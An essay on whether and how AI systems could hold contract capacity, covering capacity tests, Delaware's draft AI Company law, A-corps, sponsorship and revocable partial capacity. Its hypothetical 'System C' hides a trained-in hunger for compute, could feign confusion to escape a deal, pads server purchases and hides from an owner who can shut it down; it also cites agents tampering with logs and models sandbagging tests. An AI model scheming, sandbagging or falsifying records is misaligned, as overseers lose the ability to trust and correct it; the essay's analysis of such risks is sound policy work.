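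The rule makes sense for a woman with amnesia because she has other help in keeping to her lease. She has a signed copy, a bank that pays the rent every month, and a landlord who will remind her. The system has only what its operator supplies. If next month's conversation begins without the contract, the system will have no information about what it promised.

A stricter test of memory at the time of signing would not help a system perform a contract that it later forgets. A statute could instead require the operator to show the system the contract whenever the system acts on the same subject. Someone other than the operator should keep the official copy, so that the system does not have to rely on the other party's record of what they agreed.

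System C has been running for months, and its memory of that time is probably not word for word. Long-running agents often work from summaries of their earlier activity, and a summary might include the delivery date but omit the exception in clause 40. An examiner could test this in the middle of a long job by arranging an event that triggers clause 40, without mentioning the clause, and seeing whether the system reacts.

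### Telling understanding from fluent repetition

Clinicians often check whether a patient has understood a treatment by asking her to explain it in her own words. This works because people who cannot follow an explanation usually can't rephrase it. Language models are very good at rephrasing, so a good paraphrase is much weaker evidence that they can use what they have read.

The evidence suggests that models handle legal matters better when answering questions than when acting. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, and later models are far stronger. But models have done worse when a legal problem came up unannounced in other work. The AI systems that nearly made an illegal onion contract in Anthropic's shop could very probably have described the statute if someone had asked, and Cosentino and colleagues' negotiating agents knew what the other side valued. These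 systems had the information but failed to use it, which is roughly the problem the New York court dealt with in Grace Ortelere's case.

A bar exam is a poor substitute for a capacity test, for much the same reason that a memory quiz is. *Considerations for legal, ethical, and effective practice in dementia research* warns that scores on standard cognitive tests cannot settle whether someone has capacity, which varies from one decision to another. In focus groups for *Assessing Older Adults’ Decision-Making Capacity for Independent Living*, health workers reported that their colleagues often confused such scores with capacity.

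An examiner could use tasks in which rephrasing doesn't help:

- Change who bears the loss if a delivery fails, and see whether the system changes its price.
- Use invented terms that the contract itself defines, so that the system cannot rely on similar contracts in its training data.
- Have the system carry out the contract over a simulated month in which a duty arises and nobody points it out.

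Some philosophers would deny that a system that passed all of these tests understood anything. Contract law can leave that question open, because a system that raises its price when a clause gives it more risk is using that clause to make its decision.

### System C is offered computing time

Suppose System C's developer suspects a flaw in its training but cannot find it. The developer offers the system 1,000 hours of computing time, for any harmless purpose, if it discloses a flaw that the developer did not know about and can reproduce. There is such a flaw, because the training rewarded System C for keeping servers in reserve, and it came to want computing capacity for its own sake. A new statute makes the bargain enforceable if System C is able to make this decision, and an examiner assesses System C on the four clinical abilities.

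Any language model can easily express a choice, so a single "yes" is weak evidence of decision-making ability. The examiner therefore repeats the offer in different words the next day, and again while System C is busy with the servers. System C, which has been trying to get computing capacity for months, accepts each time.

On the test of understanding, System C restates the terms correctly, and the examiner then starts to alter them. System C has to recognize that it would earn nothing for a flaw the developer had already found. It also has to name the foreseeable consequences of disclosing a flaw, mainly that the developer will retrain it.

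Appreciation means that System C applies all this to itself. If it accurately explains what retraining does to a model, but plans how to use its hours after retraining as if it would still want them, it resembles a patient who understands a diagnosis but does not believe it applies to them. Its suspicions are harder to score, because a patient who believes that the doctor's offer is a trick may be showing a symptom of illness, while System C has good reason to suspect another test. Given Ward's evidence on models' self-knowledge, System C could also sincerely offer a plausible but false explanation of the flaw. It would then earn nothing, because the developer has to be able to reproduce the flaw, but a sincere mistake would not by itself show that it lacked the ability to make the decision.

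An examiner can test reasoning with numbers. Suppose System C expects to collect another 400 hours if it keeps quiet, but there is an even chance that the developer will catch it first and leave it with nothing. Silence is then worth 200 hours. The deal is worth 1,000 hours multiplied by the chance that the developer delivers them and that they still serve something System C wants, so System C should accept if that chance is above 20 per cent. The examiner can change the chance by changing the terms. If a third party holds the hours in advance for a purpose that System C has already chosen, the chance might be 90 per cent and the deal worth 900 hours. If the developer delivers the hours only after retraining, the chance might be 10 per cent and the deal worth 100. A system that weighs the terms will accept the first offer and refuse the second, while one that accepts both is probably just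 being agreeable.

But System C cannot explain this reasoning without mentioning the 400 hours, which would reveal much of what the developer is trying to buy. If it leaves them out, its refusal of the worse offer may look irrational, and the examiner may conclude that it cannot reason. The assessment is fair only if the examiner does not share the answers with the developer. It would also help if the developer did not choose or pay the examiner, who might otherwise be more inclined to find good judgement when the system accepts the developer's offer than when it refuses.

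If System C answers candidly, it should pass. System D should pass too, though it may have no flaw to sell. System B would restate every term perfectly but fail on reasoning, because its answer would depend on the order of the options. System A would fail on appreciation, because it has no situation of its own for the terms to affect.

### Supported decisions

Article 12 of the 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities challenges this whole method. It requires countries to recognise that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity means both holding rights and exercising them, while mental capacity means skill in making decisions, which differs from person to person. The UN committee that monitors the Convention holds that poor mental capacity never justifies taking away legal capacity. In its 2014 commentary, the committee objects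 to functional tests in particular, because they presume that an assessor can judge the workings of another person's mind, and then deny a basic right to anyone who fails.

The committee wants countries to help people make their own decisions instead of letting others decide for them. Article 12, which Di Fazio and colleagues quote, calls for access to "the support they may require in exercising their legal capacity". Its effect on contracts is unsettled. Varney, in *Redefining Contractual Capacity*, observes that the Convention does not mention contract capacity and gives no clear guidance on how legal and mental capacity are linked. She argues for a new definition that serves social interests as well as the security of transactions. Under a compromise in place in Italy since 2004, a judge can appoint a "support administrator" and specify the areas of life in which the person needs one.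 *Project DECIDE II*, a randomised trial, is testing supported decisions about future care with people who have dementia.

The Convention's main argument does not extend to AI systems, because it rests on the equality of human beings and opposes laws that take from disabled people a status that other adults have. The committee's doubt that assessors can know what goes on in a mind does apply to AI, probably with more force, but its consequences are different. When an assessor may be wrong about a person, it is safer to leave her capacity in place, because losing it harms someone who certainly matters. Mistakenly granting capacity to an AI system could harm the people who deal with it, so uncertainty alone is no reason to grant it.

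The idea of support is easier to apply to AI systems, and the support could be quite mechanical. A supporter could give System B each choice in both orders and accept only the answers that matched. A trader could then no longer exploit the order of the options, though System B might never manage to choose between computing time and a say in its retraining.

Article 12 requires support to be free of conflicts of interest and undue influence, and such a supporter is hard to find for an AI system. The developer knows the system best, but it is often the other party to the contract and may own whatever the system earns. A second instance of the same model would share its weaknesses and, in System C's case, probably its unintended goals. The goals of another company's model would be just as hard to check, and its developer might be a competitor. A charity has no stake in the price but may depend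 on AI companies for donations. A public guardian would be free of commercial pressure, but the state employing the guardian would also be responsible for public safety.

Supporters under Article 12 help people do what they want, even if others think it isn't best for them. Besides the conflict over money, supporting System C in this way would help a misaligned system get computing capacity.

The closest existing role is probably a lawyer's. A lawyer can be loyal to a client she distrusts and keep his secrets, but she may not help him commit a crime. A court could appoint a lawyer for System C and pay her from a fund outside the developer's control, and she could hear its reasoning about the 400 hours without passing it on. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems a comprehensive right to privacy, so a legislature that followed them would have to make an exception for these conversations.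 In many places lawyers may also reveal a client's plans to cause serious harm, so the worse System C's plans were, the less it could safely tell her. As with a guardian, the cost would limit the arrangement to large bargains.

### What a pass would show

Passing the test is evidence that a system could make one decision in one setting on one day. It doesn't show whether the system's goals are good, or whether it will still try to perform the contract after its next update. System C and System D both pass, so a legislature that feared System C would need another criterion to exclude it. The test would be more useful to a legislature that wanted to protect weak parties, because it excludes System B for the weakness that a trader would exploit.

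A system can fail these tests on purpose much more easily than it can pass them by luck. One that does not weigh terms is unlikely to respond correctly to dozens of altered drafts, but a capable one could pretend to be confused, as models have sometimes underperformed on other tests. It would have a motive to pretend if failing the test let it cancel a contract. System C, for example, could hand over the flaw, come to regret the deal, and then demand to cancel it by claiming that it had never appreciated what retraining would mean.

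People can try this too, and courts then have to reconstruct a state of mind from letters, witnesses and doctors, as the New York judges did four years after Grace Ortelere chose her pension. Courts could have better evidence for an AI system, from the same stored copies that could expose a trained-in preference. An independent examiner could repeat the offer to a copy of System C saved on the day it signed, before it had any regrets.

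## Certification, sponsorship and registration

A legislature could let an AI system make enforceable contracts based on who vouches for it and what money backs its obligations. Nobody would then have to measure the system's power, its preferences or its understanding of the detailed terms of a contract. Landlords already do something similar with students who may not keep up with the rent. They rarely test a student's judgement, and instead ask a parent to guarantee the lease or take a larger deposit.

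Such a statute would need to require an AI system to have a sponsor, a person or company that answers for the system's obligations. It might also need to provide for a certifier to confirm that the system is fit to make contracts, and a public register where the other party could look up the sponsor and certifier.

### Delaware's draft

Delaware is considering a law of roughly this kind. In 2022 the state was the legal home of 68 per cent of the Fortune 500 list of the largest American companies, according to the law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026). The Delaware General Assembly's June 2026 draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC).

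An AI agent manages the AIC and runs its business. A single owner, called the member, supplies the money. The AIC can own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Contract capacity belongs to the company, and the AI agent only has authority to bind it, as the café's software had authority to bind the café owner. A state could therefore allow AICs while denying legal personhood to AI systems. Tennessee's code already does something similar. It excludes AI from the definition of a person but, as Arbel and colleagues note, recognises organisations that run on a "consensus algorithm".

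The draft is not yet law, and it needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax. In late October 2026 James Comer, who chairs the main investigative committee of the US House of Representatives, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan by 9 November, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). On 30 November, Fasken reported that the bill was waiting for the legislature to return in January 2027. Fasken also describes a rule requiring each AIC to have guardrails encoded in it before it starts work. The June draft has no such rule, so the text may still be changing.

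AICs would exist only in a "regulatory sandbox", a trial in which approved businesses are exempt from some rules and supervised more closely. The sandbox would last 30 months, and each business would have to finish its test within 24 months. The Act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it.

### What the committee examines

Any entity organised under Delaware law can apply if it is also the kind of entity that may own an AIC. An individual can't apply, but she can form a Delaware company and apply through that. The application must include:

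- the criminal convictions, civil judgments and regulatory proceedings of the applicant and its key staff
- the benefits of the proposed business, and its risks to customers and to the public
- a plan for testing the business and for winding it down, including emergency measures to stop unauthorised activity by the AI agent
- proof that the applicant and the AIC have enough capital
- a sworn statement that the applicant has the technical and operational ability to terminate the agent when its test ends, or sooner if officials end it

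A committee with ten voting members decides on applications. The Secretary of State chairs it, and only two of the ten seats are for people with experience in developing or implementing AI. The committee must determine whether the applicant has shown an "adequate understanding" of what it wants to test and has a sufficient plan to test, monitor, assess and terminate it while protecting the other parties from a failure. The committee normally has 30 days to decide, and nobody can appeal its decision.

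Nearly everything on this list concerns the applicant. The applicant must understand the AI system and be able to stop it, but the draft requires no test of the system's goals, preferences or judgement. It does define an AI agent as software that acts without routine human supervision to achieve "specific, predetermined goals", and nobody predetermined System C's goals. But no official is responsible for checking an agent's goals, and System C's owner would honestly describe the goals it had intended the system to have.

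Under the draft, a court would presume that the agent knows anything it can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training", and that it intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its acts. This presumption replaces one of the hardest questions in a capacity test. Anthropic's shopkeeper, which nearly agreed to an illegal onion contract, would count as knowing the statute if it could have worked out the rule from its training. An owner would find it hard to escape a bargain by arguing that the agent was confused. This is harsh on the owner, but the other party would not have to prove what happened inside the software.

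There is a good practical case for examining the company, because officials can check a balance sheet in an afternoon, while the tests of preferences and understanding take much longer and can give conflicting answers. The committee may also add eligibility requirements, such as an evaluation of the AI system.

### Capital, disclosure and records

The owner must put in cash at the start and add more whenever the AIC falls below the draft's standard of adequate capital. The AIC must be able to pay its debts as they fall due and have enough capital for its business. Its total assets must also exceed its liabilities plus a minimum amount, and its cash must at least equal that minimum. The Secretary of State sets the minimum, and the draft gives no figure.

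Suppose an AIC's assets must exceed its liabilities by more than $100,000. An AIC with assets of $250,000 and liabilities of $140,000 passes, because the difference is $110,000. If a customer then brings a claim that the accountants value at $30,000, its liabilities rise to $170,000. It now needs assets of more than $270,000, so the owner has to add more than $20,000.

Read literally, this duty is unlimited. A $5 million judgment against the AIC, for example, would be a liability that its assets must exceed, and a creditor can enforce the duty on the company's behalf. But another section protects the owner from the AIC's debts. A court would have to decide which rule prevails, and the company's entire value to its owner might depend on the answer.

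Before dealing with anyone, the AIC must disclose its owner's name and registration number, the legal protection its owner has, the expected end date of the test, and where to complain. It must also make clear that Delaware does not endorse it. It does not have to disclose how much capital it has or describe the AI agent unless the committee requires it to. A supplier deciding whether to give 60 days' credit would probably want to know both things.

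The Delaware draft seems to limit these dealings to other organisations. It allows tests only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. This may be unintended, since other provisions refer to consumer protection, but as drafted an AIC could not sell a sofa to a private customer.

The manager must also document every action it takes in a signed record. System C would therefore write the log that officials use to check on it, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs. The draft partly addresses this problem by counting everything the agent receives and produces as a record and requiring the owner to keep the test's records for two years after the test ends. Those records will be harder for the agent to falsify if the owner's own equipment captures them.

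### Whether a promise to the AI system would bind anyone

Suppose System C's developer forms an AIC, becomes its member and appoints System C as manager. The developer promises the AIC 1,000 hours of computing time if System C reveals the flaw in its training. System C reveals it, and the developer delivers nothing.

The AIC has a contract and can sue in its own name. But under section 81-702 of the draft, only the member can start a lawsuit for the AIC, so the developer, as the member, would have to sue itself. John Nay, who runs the legal AI company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, write in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026) that an AIC can sue "at the agent's direction". The June draft does not give the agent that power.

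If the developer did deliver the hours, they would belong to the AIC, which the developer owns. The developer could distribute them to itself as long as the AIC kept enough capital, or dissolve the AIC at any time and keep whatever remained after paying its creditors. As the AIC's member, the developer owes it duties of loyalty and care, but here too only the developer could bring the AIC's claim.

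System C also could not enforce a promise in the operating agreement, the AIC's internal rulebook, because the draft lets only the AIC and the member enforce that agreement. The draft still binds the AI agent to it, whether or not the agent has signed.

System C would be better off if the party making the promise did not own the AIC. The foundation that Stastny and his co-authors imagine for deals with early schemers could own the AIC through a Delaware corporation. The developer would then promise the hours to the AIC, and the foundation could sue if the developer did not provide them. Unlike a promise to a charity, this would give System C daily control of the hours. System C would still depend on the foundation's goodwill, and the arrangement would have to end when the test did. The foundation would also have to swear that it could terminate the agent, which would be difficult if System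 C ran on the developer's machines.

### A-corps and Brensing's two companies

Arbel and colleagues call their registered company an "A-corp". It would work in four steps:

1. A person registers the A-corp and appears in the public record as its owner.
2. The owner gives a secret digital key to an AI manager.
3. The manager issues tokens with narrower powers to other systems. One copy might only inspect network settings, while another could spend up to $100.
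4. Anyone dealing with the A-corp checks the digital signature against a national register.

The law would treat every properly signed action as the A-corp's own. If a junior copy used its token to buy the wrong thing, the A-corp could not argue that the copy had acted outside its role. A supplier would not need to know how many systems were involved or whether the one that placed an order in January was still running in March.

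Arbel and colleagues' scheme relies on incentives and selection rather than an entry test for AI systems. A manager has reason to be careful about sharing its key, because a system with other goals will spend the company's money on them. Careless A-corps run out of money and can no longer buy the computing power they need, so the survivors should be companies that pursue coherent goals.

This could be a cheap substitute for tests of agency and stable preferences, but the creditors of failed A-corps would bear the losses. Selection also favours coherent goals whether or not anyone intended them. System C, which for months has had the goal of gaining computing capacity, might run a very durable A-corp. Arbel and colleagues accept that a system could behave well until it was strong enough to stop doing so. They reply that an A-corp leads such a system to gather resources where courts can see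 and confiscate them, and that other A-corps with a stake in trade would have reason to oppose it. This reply is fairly convincing for servers that System C buys through its A-corp, but less so for servers it gets in other ways.

An A-corp would be more useful to System C than an AIC in one respect, because whoever holds the master key can make the company's contracts and settle its lawsuits. But Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that an owner who disliked the system's private goals might take all the assets as dividends and wind the company up. They add that the owner of a profitable A-corp might prefer to pay the system a "salary" by letting it use some of the assets for its own purposes. The owner could withdraw that permission, so System C would be relying on the owner's wish to keep a good manager.

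Karsten Brensing, an independent researcher who runs the AGI Rights Project, wants a similar structure for a different reason. In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), he argues that people should prepare to cooperate with AI systems while it is uncertain whether the systems have experiences or interests. Under his proposal, an AI system runs an operating company from day to day. A holding company owns the operating company, acts as its director, and can veto its decisions or shut the AI system down. A person with a legal duty of care controls the holding company.

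The operating company's founding documents would commit half of its net profits to research, legal work and political advocacy on AI governance and the possible recognition of AI systems. The company would keep the other half. Changing these terms would require a public justification and an outside review, so the owner could not quietly take the money. Brensing is developing a pilot with a limited company in Cyprus.

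He pays more attention to the AI system than Delaware's drafters do, and lists eleven observable markers of autonomy, including setting its own sub-goals, planning over long periods and adjusting its behaviour in response to ethical criticism. But he sets no threshold, and System C would show most of the markers as clearly as System D.

| | Delaware draft | A-corp | Brensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | One person or Delaware entity | People named in a public record | A holding company that one person controls |
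| What the AI system must show | That it acts autonomously on predetermined goals | Nothing beyond holding a valid key | Markers of autonomy, with no pass mark |
| Could the AI system make the company sue its owner? | No | Perhaps, until the owner winds it up | The holding company could veto it |

### When the developer vouches for its own system

None of these schemes requires a certificate from the developer, but a legislature might well want one, because the developer knows most about its system. It has the training data, the earlier versions and the results of unpublished tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) describes developers of the most advanced models as having "exclusive control" over design, training data, testing and safety mechanisms. A sponsor may know far less. For example, a haulage firm that rents a model to manage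 its AIC would have to show Delaware's committee that it understood the system, but it would learn most of what it knew from the developer's documentation.

The same developer may also be the other party to the contract. If System C offers to sell its developer a report on System C's flaws, the certificate determines whether the developer's promise is binding. The developer could refuse to certify System C, hoping to get the report for free. Or it could certify System C, take the report, and then claim the certificate was mistaken to avoid paying. A statute could prevent the second abuse by holding certifiers to their own certificates, but to prevent the first it would have to let someone else certify the system.

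Developers also have a stake in the result. A developer that sells AI managers to businesses would profit from every certificate, since customers would pay less for a manager that could not qualify. A developer that wanted to keep control of its model would have the same reason to fail the model as to hold it below a capability threshold. Either developer might test honestly and still decide doubtful cases in its own favor.

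The most awkward conflict arises after certification, because the developer can still change the system. The Delaware draft requires the operating agreement to summarise the agent's structure, abilities and training, but lets the owner change all three without amending the agreement as long as the summary stays correct. A summary such as "a language model trained to manage warehouses" would stay correct through almost any retraining. The summary is also not part of the AIC's public filing, because a certificate of formation may contain only a short list of items such as names, addresses and the company's purpose.

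A statute could tie the certificate to one version of the system, identified by a digital fingerprint of its weights, its instructions and the tools it can use. Any change would then require a new certificate, or at least a notice to the other parties to its contracts. That would be expensive for a developer that updates its models every few weeks, and a long-running system's memory changes every day. The statute would have to allow ordinary changes in memory, even though these are the most likely to alter the system's behaviour without anyone noticing.

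### Independent evaluators

An outside evaluator could remove some of these conflicts. Brensing would have independent auditors review the operating company every year, using tamper-resistant logs of its main decisions and payments. The auditors would check whether the company kept to its stated purposes, which is more like a financial audit than an examination of the AI system. Under the Delaware draft, officials can ask for an applicant's records at any time, but no outside evaluator has to examine the system.

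The METR and Redwood investigation at OpenAI is a better model for examining the system itself, but it required the company's permission. A statute would have to guarantee access to saved versions and training records as well as the finished product.

To keep evaluators from favouring the developers that hire them, a regulator could assign evaluators from a list and charge developers a fixed fee. It could also make an evaluator pay part of the loss when a carelessly issued certificate misleads someone. Too much liability would drive evaluators away, and there may be few who can do the work.

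Independence does not make an evaluator better at recognising a schemer. Suppose 1,000 systems apply and 50 of them are like System C. An evaluator catches 60 per cent of those and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the other 950. It certifies 20 systems like C and about 902 others, so hidden schemers make up about 2 per cent of certified systems, down from 5 per cent of applicants. But 47 or 48 of the roughly 78 rejected systems would be harmless. If systems like C learned the tests and the evaluator caught only 5 per cent of them, they would make up 5 per cent of certified systems, the same as among applicants, and the certificate would be worthless as evidence of good goals. It could still be useful evidence of competence, which is harder to fake.

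A government certifier can have interests of its own. Delaware collects more than $2 billion a year in taxes and fees from companies, about a third of its revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware. The article quotes Patibanda-Sanchez describing a new kind of company as "really a huge benefit" to those revenues. Under the draft, she would chair the committee, appoint two of its members and set the minimum capital. The state also has reasons to be careful. Frank Burns, a Delaware legislator sceptical of the plan, told Delaware Public Media that a federal takeover of company law could kill the state's business of registering companies, and a disaster involving an AIC would make such a takeover more likely.

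### Whether the company shields its owner from liability

Most public criticism of the Delaware plan concerns its protection for owners. The member does not have to pay the AIC's debts merely because it owns the AIC. If the AIC had enough capital at the time, the member also cannot be held liable for the AIC's acts by treating the AIC as its instrument or agent. The member loses this protection if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or let the AIC do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the lawyer who drafted most of the bill, told Spotlight Delaware that this protection was the incentive to take part.

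Burns thinks it will "encourage riskier models to be used". The arithmetic is consistent with this if the owner has little capital at stake. Suppose an owner can choose a safe model that earns $200,000 a year or a riskier one that earns $300,000 but has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing $4 million of damage. The riskier model earns an extra $100,000 a year but causes an average of $200,000 of damage. An owner who had to pay for all the damage would choose the safe model. If the owner could lose only $500,000 of capital, its expected loss would be $25,000 a year, and the riskier model would leave it $75,000 a year better off on average. The safe model would be more profitable for the owner only if it had more than $2 million of capital at stake.

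Several law professors share the concern. In WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia finds no overall plan for dealing with the harm that AI-run companies might cause, and David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania worries about "outsourcing liability". Andrew Baker of the University of California expects an "overly generous liability shield", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. He also reports that Ann Lipton, who writes on business law, doubts whether the liability protection would work.

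Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez reply that an AIC gives people with claims a specific company to sue, and one that has money. Its owner must keep it funded, its customers know that they are dealing with a temporary test company, and criminal and consumer law apply in full. They expect autonomous software to do business anyway, perhaps offshore and beyond the reach of any court. Arbel and colleagues, who would also limit owners' liability, add that courts can already hold owners responsible if they underfund a company or use it to commit fraud. They argue that making owners pay for harm they could not have prevented would deter nothing. Brensing says that an injured person currently has to trace blame through developers, operators and data providers, and that a company gives her one place to start.

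These answers are reasonable for a supplier, who can ask for payment in advance or refuse to deal, but they work less well for people who never chose to deal with the company. Hugging Face had no contract with the agents that broke into its systems. Arbel and colleagues make the same point about a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle, though they use it to argue that registration should eventually be compulsory. Delaware's application form covers risks to outsiders, but the committee's decision standard mentions only the protection of counterparties. The argument about prevention also doesn't fit the two-model example, since the owner could have prevented the damage by choosing the safe model.

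The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, has published a model bill that takes the opposite approach. It covers AI models trained with 10^26 operations that could cause death, serious injury or disruption to critical infrastructure. The bill would treat such a model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer, and the developer could not argue in its defence that the model "acted on its own". It would also void contracts that shift a developer's liability to other businesses, and forbid treating a model as a legal person.

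This would help the pedestrian, who could sue the developer however little money the AIC had. It would do less for the supplier with an unpaid invoice, because product liability generally covers injury and damage to property. A state could therefore adopt both laws, which would protect different people. They may conflict in some details, because the Delaware draft counts an AI agent as a "person" when referring to an AIC's manager. The model bill would rule out giving System C contract capacity in its own name.

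### The four systems with a sponsor

System A does not need a sponsor, because the shop is already liable on the system's contracts. The shop might want to move its chatbot into an AIC to limit its loss on a disastrous sofa sale to the AIC's capital. That would leave customers worse off, but most of them would be protected because AICs apparently could not deal with individuals.

System B could manage an AIC if its owner had enough money and a sensible plan. Traders could still exploit its inconsistent choices, and the owner would bear the losses first, followed by other creditors if the capital ran out. This is better than binding System B itself, because the owner has the means and a reason to fix the problem. The capital therefore protects System B's counterparties, as a test of stable preferences was meant to do.

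System C would probably pass, because its owner would vouch for it in good faith. Managing servers is an ordinary business, and an AIC in that business has to buy computing capacity. System C could buy somewhat more than the company needed and record each purchase as prudent. The owner's power to terminate System C is a safeguard as long as the owner has a reason to use that power. But it also gives System C a reason to hide, and the company offers System C little in return for honesty, since any reward would belong to the owner.

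System D would make a good manager for an AIC. Under the ordinary rules for electronic agents, it could already sign anything its owner wanted signed, so making it a manager would mainly reduce how much its owner could lose.

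## Partial capacity and its withdrawal

In Delaware's trial, a company run by an AI agent could do business only for a limited time and with certain counterparties. A statute could limit AI systems themselves similarly, letting them make only some contracts and allowing a regulator to withdraw that power. Mistakes about eligibility would then matter less, since a badly chosen system that can buy only $500 of electricity a month can't lose or take very much. But a right that a regulator can withdraw is worth less to the AI system that holds it, which is a problem if the right exists to give the system a reason to cooperate.

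### Adding rights one at a time

German law has a status between full legal person and thing, called *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, or partial legal capacity. *Teilrechtsfähigkeit for Autonomous Systems* (Schirmer 2019) illustrates it with a company its founders have not yet registered. The law treats the company as a legal subject only as far as its formation requires, so it can buy goods and hire staff but cannot do anything that depends on registration. The German term concerns which rights an entity can hold, so it is closer to partial legal personality than to partial contract capacity, though an AI system would need some of each.

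Schirmer, a law professor, wants to give AI systems this status to avoid what he calls the "humanization trap". Western legal systems presume that a person has every right unless there is a reason to withhold it. If AI systems became full legal persons, lawmakers would have to explain why the systems should not also have workers' protections or constitutional rights. Partial capacity reverses this burden, because the system starts with no rights and whoever wants it to have a particular right must show that its function requires it.

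In 2019 Schirmer thought that almost all autonomous systems functioned as "sophisticated servants". A driverless car goes where its passenger wants to go, and a trading algorithm trades for whoever deploys it. He would give such systems the legal status that servants need, for instance to settle how they form contracts for their masters. That would suit System A, although the rules on electronic agents already cover most of what it needs. It would not help anyone make a deal with System C, which pursues its own ends. Schirmer accepted that future systems might need protection from their masters, but he did not consider this urgent.

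A legislature could still apply his method to System C. If contract capacity exists to make deals credible, the system needs a right to payment, some way to sue, and some control over what it earns, but not the right to marry, vote or run a company.

The unregistered German company occupies the kind of in-between position of personhood that the New York judge did not recognize. Gruber, in *Legal Subjects and Partial Legal Subjects*, describes partial legal capacity as one of the intermediate stages in the gradual development of the law's idea of a legal subject. Mocanu (2022), in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, argues that partial capacity makes sense for AI only if legal personhood is a bundle of separate rights and duties that lawmakers can grant in different combinations.

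Mocanu also describes how the European Parliament proposed a future status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots in 2017, but saw "no need" for it in 2020. The main objection was that holding a party liable achieves little if it owns nothing. A sponsor's capital would answer that objection.

### Limits on subject, value and duration

A limit works best if the other party can tell whether a contract falls within it. Limits by subject are often easy to check, because a company selling electricity knows what it is selling. Limits by purpose are harder to check, since System C could use the same rented server to store a customer's files or to run experiments on itself. A statute could allow System C to rent servers only from providers that record what their customers run and report it to a regulator.

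A limit on the value of each contract is easy to evade. If no contract may exceed $10,000, a system that wants $200,000 of computing time can sign 20 contracts. A limit on the total the system owes at one time would prevent this, but suppliers would need a register of its existing debts that they could check before signing. The natural limit is the amount of the sponsor's deposit. If System B's sponsor has deposited $50,000 and the system can never owe more than that, the deposit will cover its debts to suppliers even when traders exploit its changing preferences.

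Limiting a contract's duration keeps it from outlasting the evidence about the system. If an examiner retests a system every six months, a five-year contract relies on tests that nobody has yet run. But a six-month cap would prevent System C from selling a promise not to misuse its access for a year. It may be better to allow longer contracts and specify in advance what happens to them if the system fails a retest.

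The statute must also settle what happens to a contract that exceeds the system's limits. Company law once treated contracts beyond a company's stated purposes as void. The rule left suppliers unpaid for goods they had delivered in good faith, and modern statutes have largely abandoned it. For AI systems, the statute could bind the sponsor to such a contract if the other party had no reason to think it was forbidden, and void the contract if the other party knew it was.

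Systems C and D would get the same limits. System D would lose little, but a legislature would forbid the contracts that System C most seeks.

### Rights to withhold

Some limits should probably apply to every AI system, however well it does on a test. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems three rights for the sake of human safety.

Giving AI systems a right to improve themselves could weaken their contracts with people. Some American state constitutions guarantee public schooling, which gives people a similar right to become more capable. But people learn slowly, while an AI system might improve very quickly, which could suddenly change the payoffs in Salib and Goldstein's model. If people expected AI systems to become far stronger, they would have less reason to keep their promises, and AI systems would have less reason to trust them.

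Another is a right to reproduce. Raising a child takes years, while copying a model is about as easy as copying a file. If AI systems had a right to copy themselves without supervision, they could soon outnumber people many times over. A system that could easily coordinate with its copies might no longer prefer trading with people to attacking them.

A system with a comprehensive right to privacy could use it to hide the development of dangerous abilities. Salib and Goldstein also draw on research about war. Two sides that cannot judge their chances of winning find it harder to compromise, so secrecy about what AI systems can do would make conflict more likely.

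Withholding these rights leaves open what happens to contracts that get around the prohibition. System C could pay a contractor to retrain it, or to keep a copy of its weights abroad, and a court would have to decide whether the contractor could sue for his fee. Contractors would be more reluctant to make such agreements if the statute made them void.

A statute should also limit the system's loss of privacy. A trading partner with access to a system's weights could run a copy and find the lowest price the system would accept. Salib and Goldstein's reasons require only that regulators be able to inspect the system, so a statute could forbid regulators to share what they learn with its trading partners.

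Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on political rights. AI systems without votes might fear that a future government would tax away everything they earned. But foreign companies can't vote either, and few governments tax them that heavily, because this would destroy the benefits of trading with them.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that all of this reasoning concerns only human safety. They suggest that denying an AI system privacy might not harm it if it does not value privacy. Before agreeing, someone who thinks AI welfare matters would want evidence that the system does not value privacy.

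### What a power to withdraw costs

A regulator needs some power to withdraw capacity, since System B might pass its first test and fail after an update, or System C might start buying servers that no customer needs. But if a regulator could withdraw capacity at will, an AI system could doubt that its capacity would last, just as it would doubt a right against shutdown granted on its own. Trade gives the public a reason to leave the capacity in place, but an official who suspends one system bears almost none of the loss of trade, and one who doesn't would be blamed if the system did harm.

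In Salib and Goldstein's example, each round of trade is worth 4 and an attack is worth 10, so three rounds are enough to keep the peace. A system that expects to lose its capacity after two rounds gets only 8 by cooperating, so it does better to attack. Whatever the numbers, ending trade sooner makes peace less valuable without changing the value of an attack.

The mere risk of suspension has a similar effect. Suppose a system looks three rounds ahead, and after each round there is a 20 per cent chance that the regulator will end its capacity for good. The rounds are then worth 4, 3.2 and 2.56, or about 9.8 in total.

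| Chance of losing capacity after each round | Expected value of cooperating | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | Cooperate |
| 5 per cent | 11.4 | Cooperate |
| 15 per cent | 10.3 | Cooperate |
| 20 per cent | 9.8 | Attack |
| 60 per cent | 6.2 | Attack |

The threat of suspension for breaking a contract strengthens an AI system's incentive to cooperate, because it gives the system something to lose. Withdrawing contract capacity for reasons unrelated to the system's conduct weakens that incentive.

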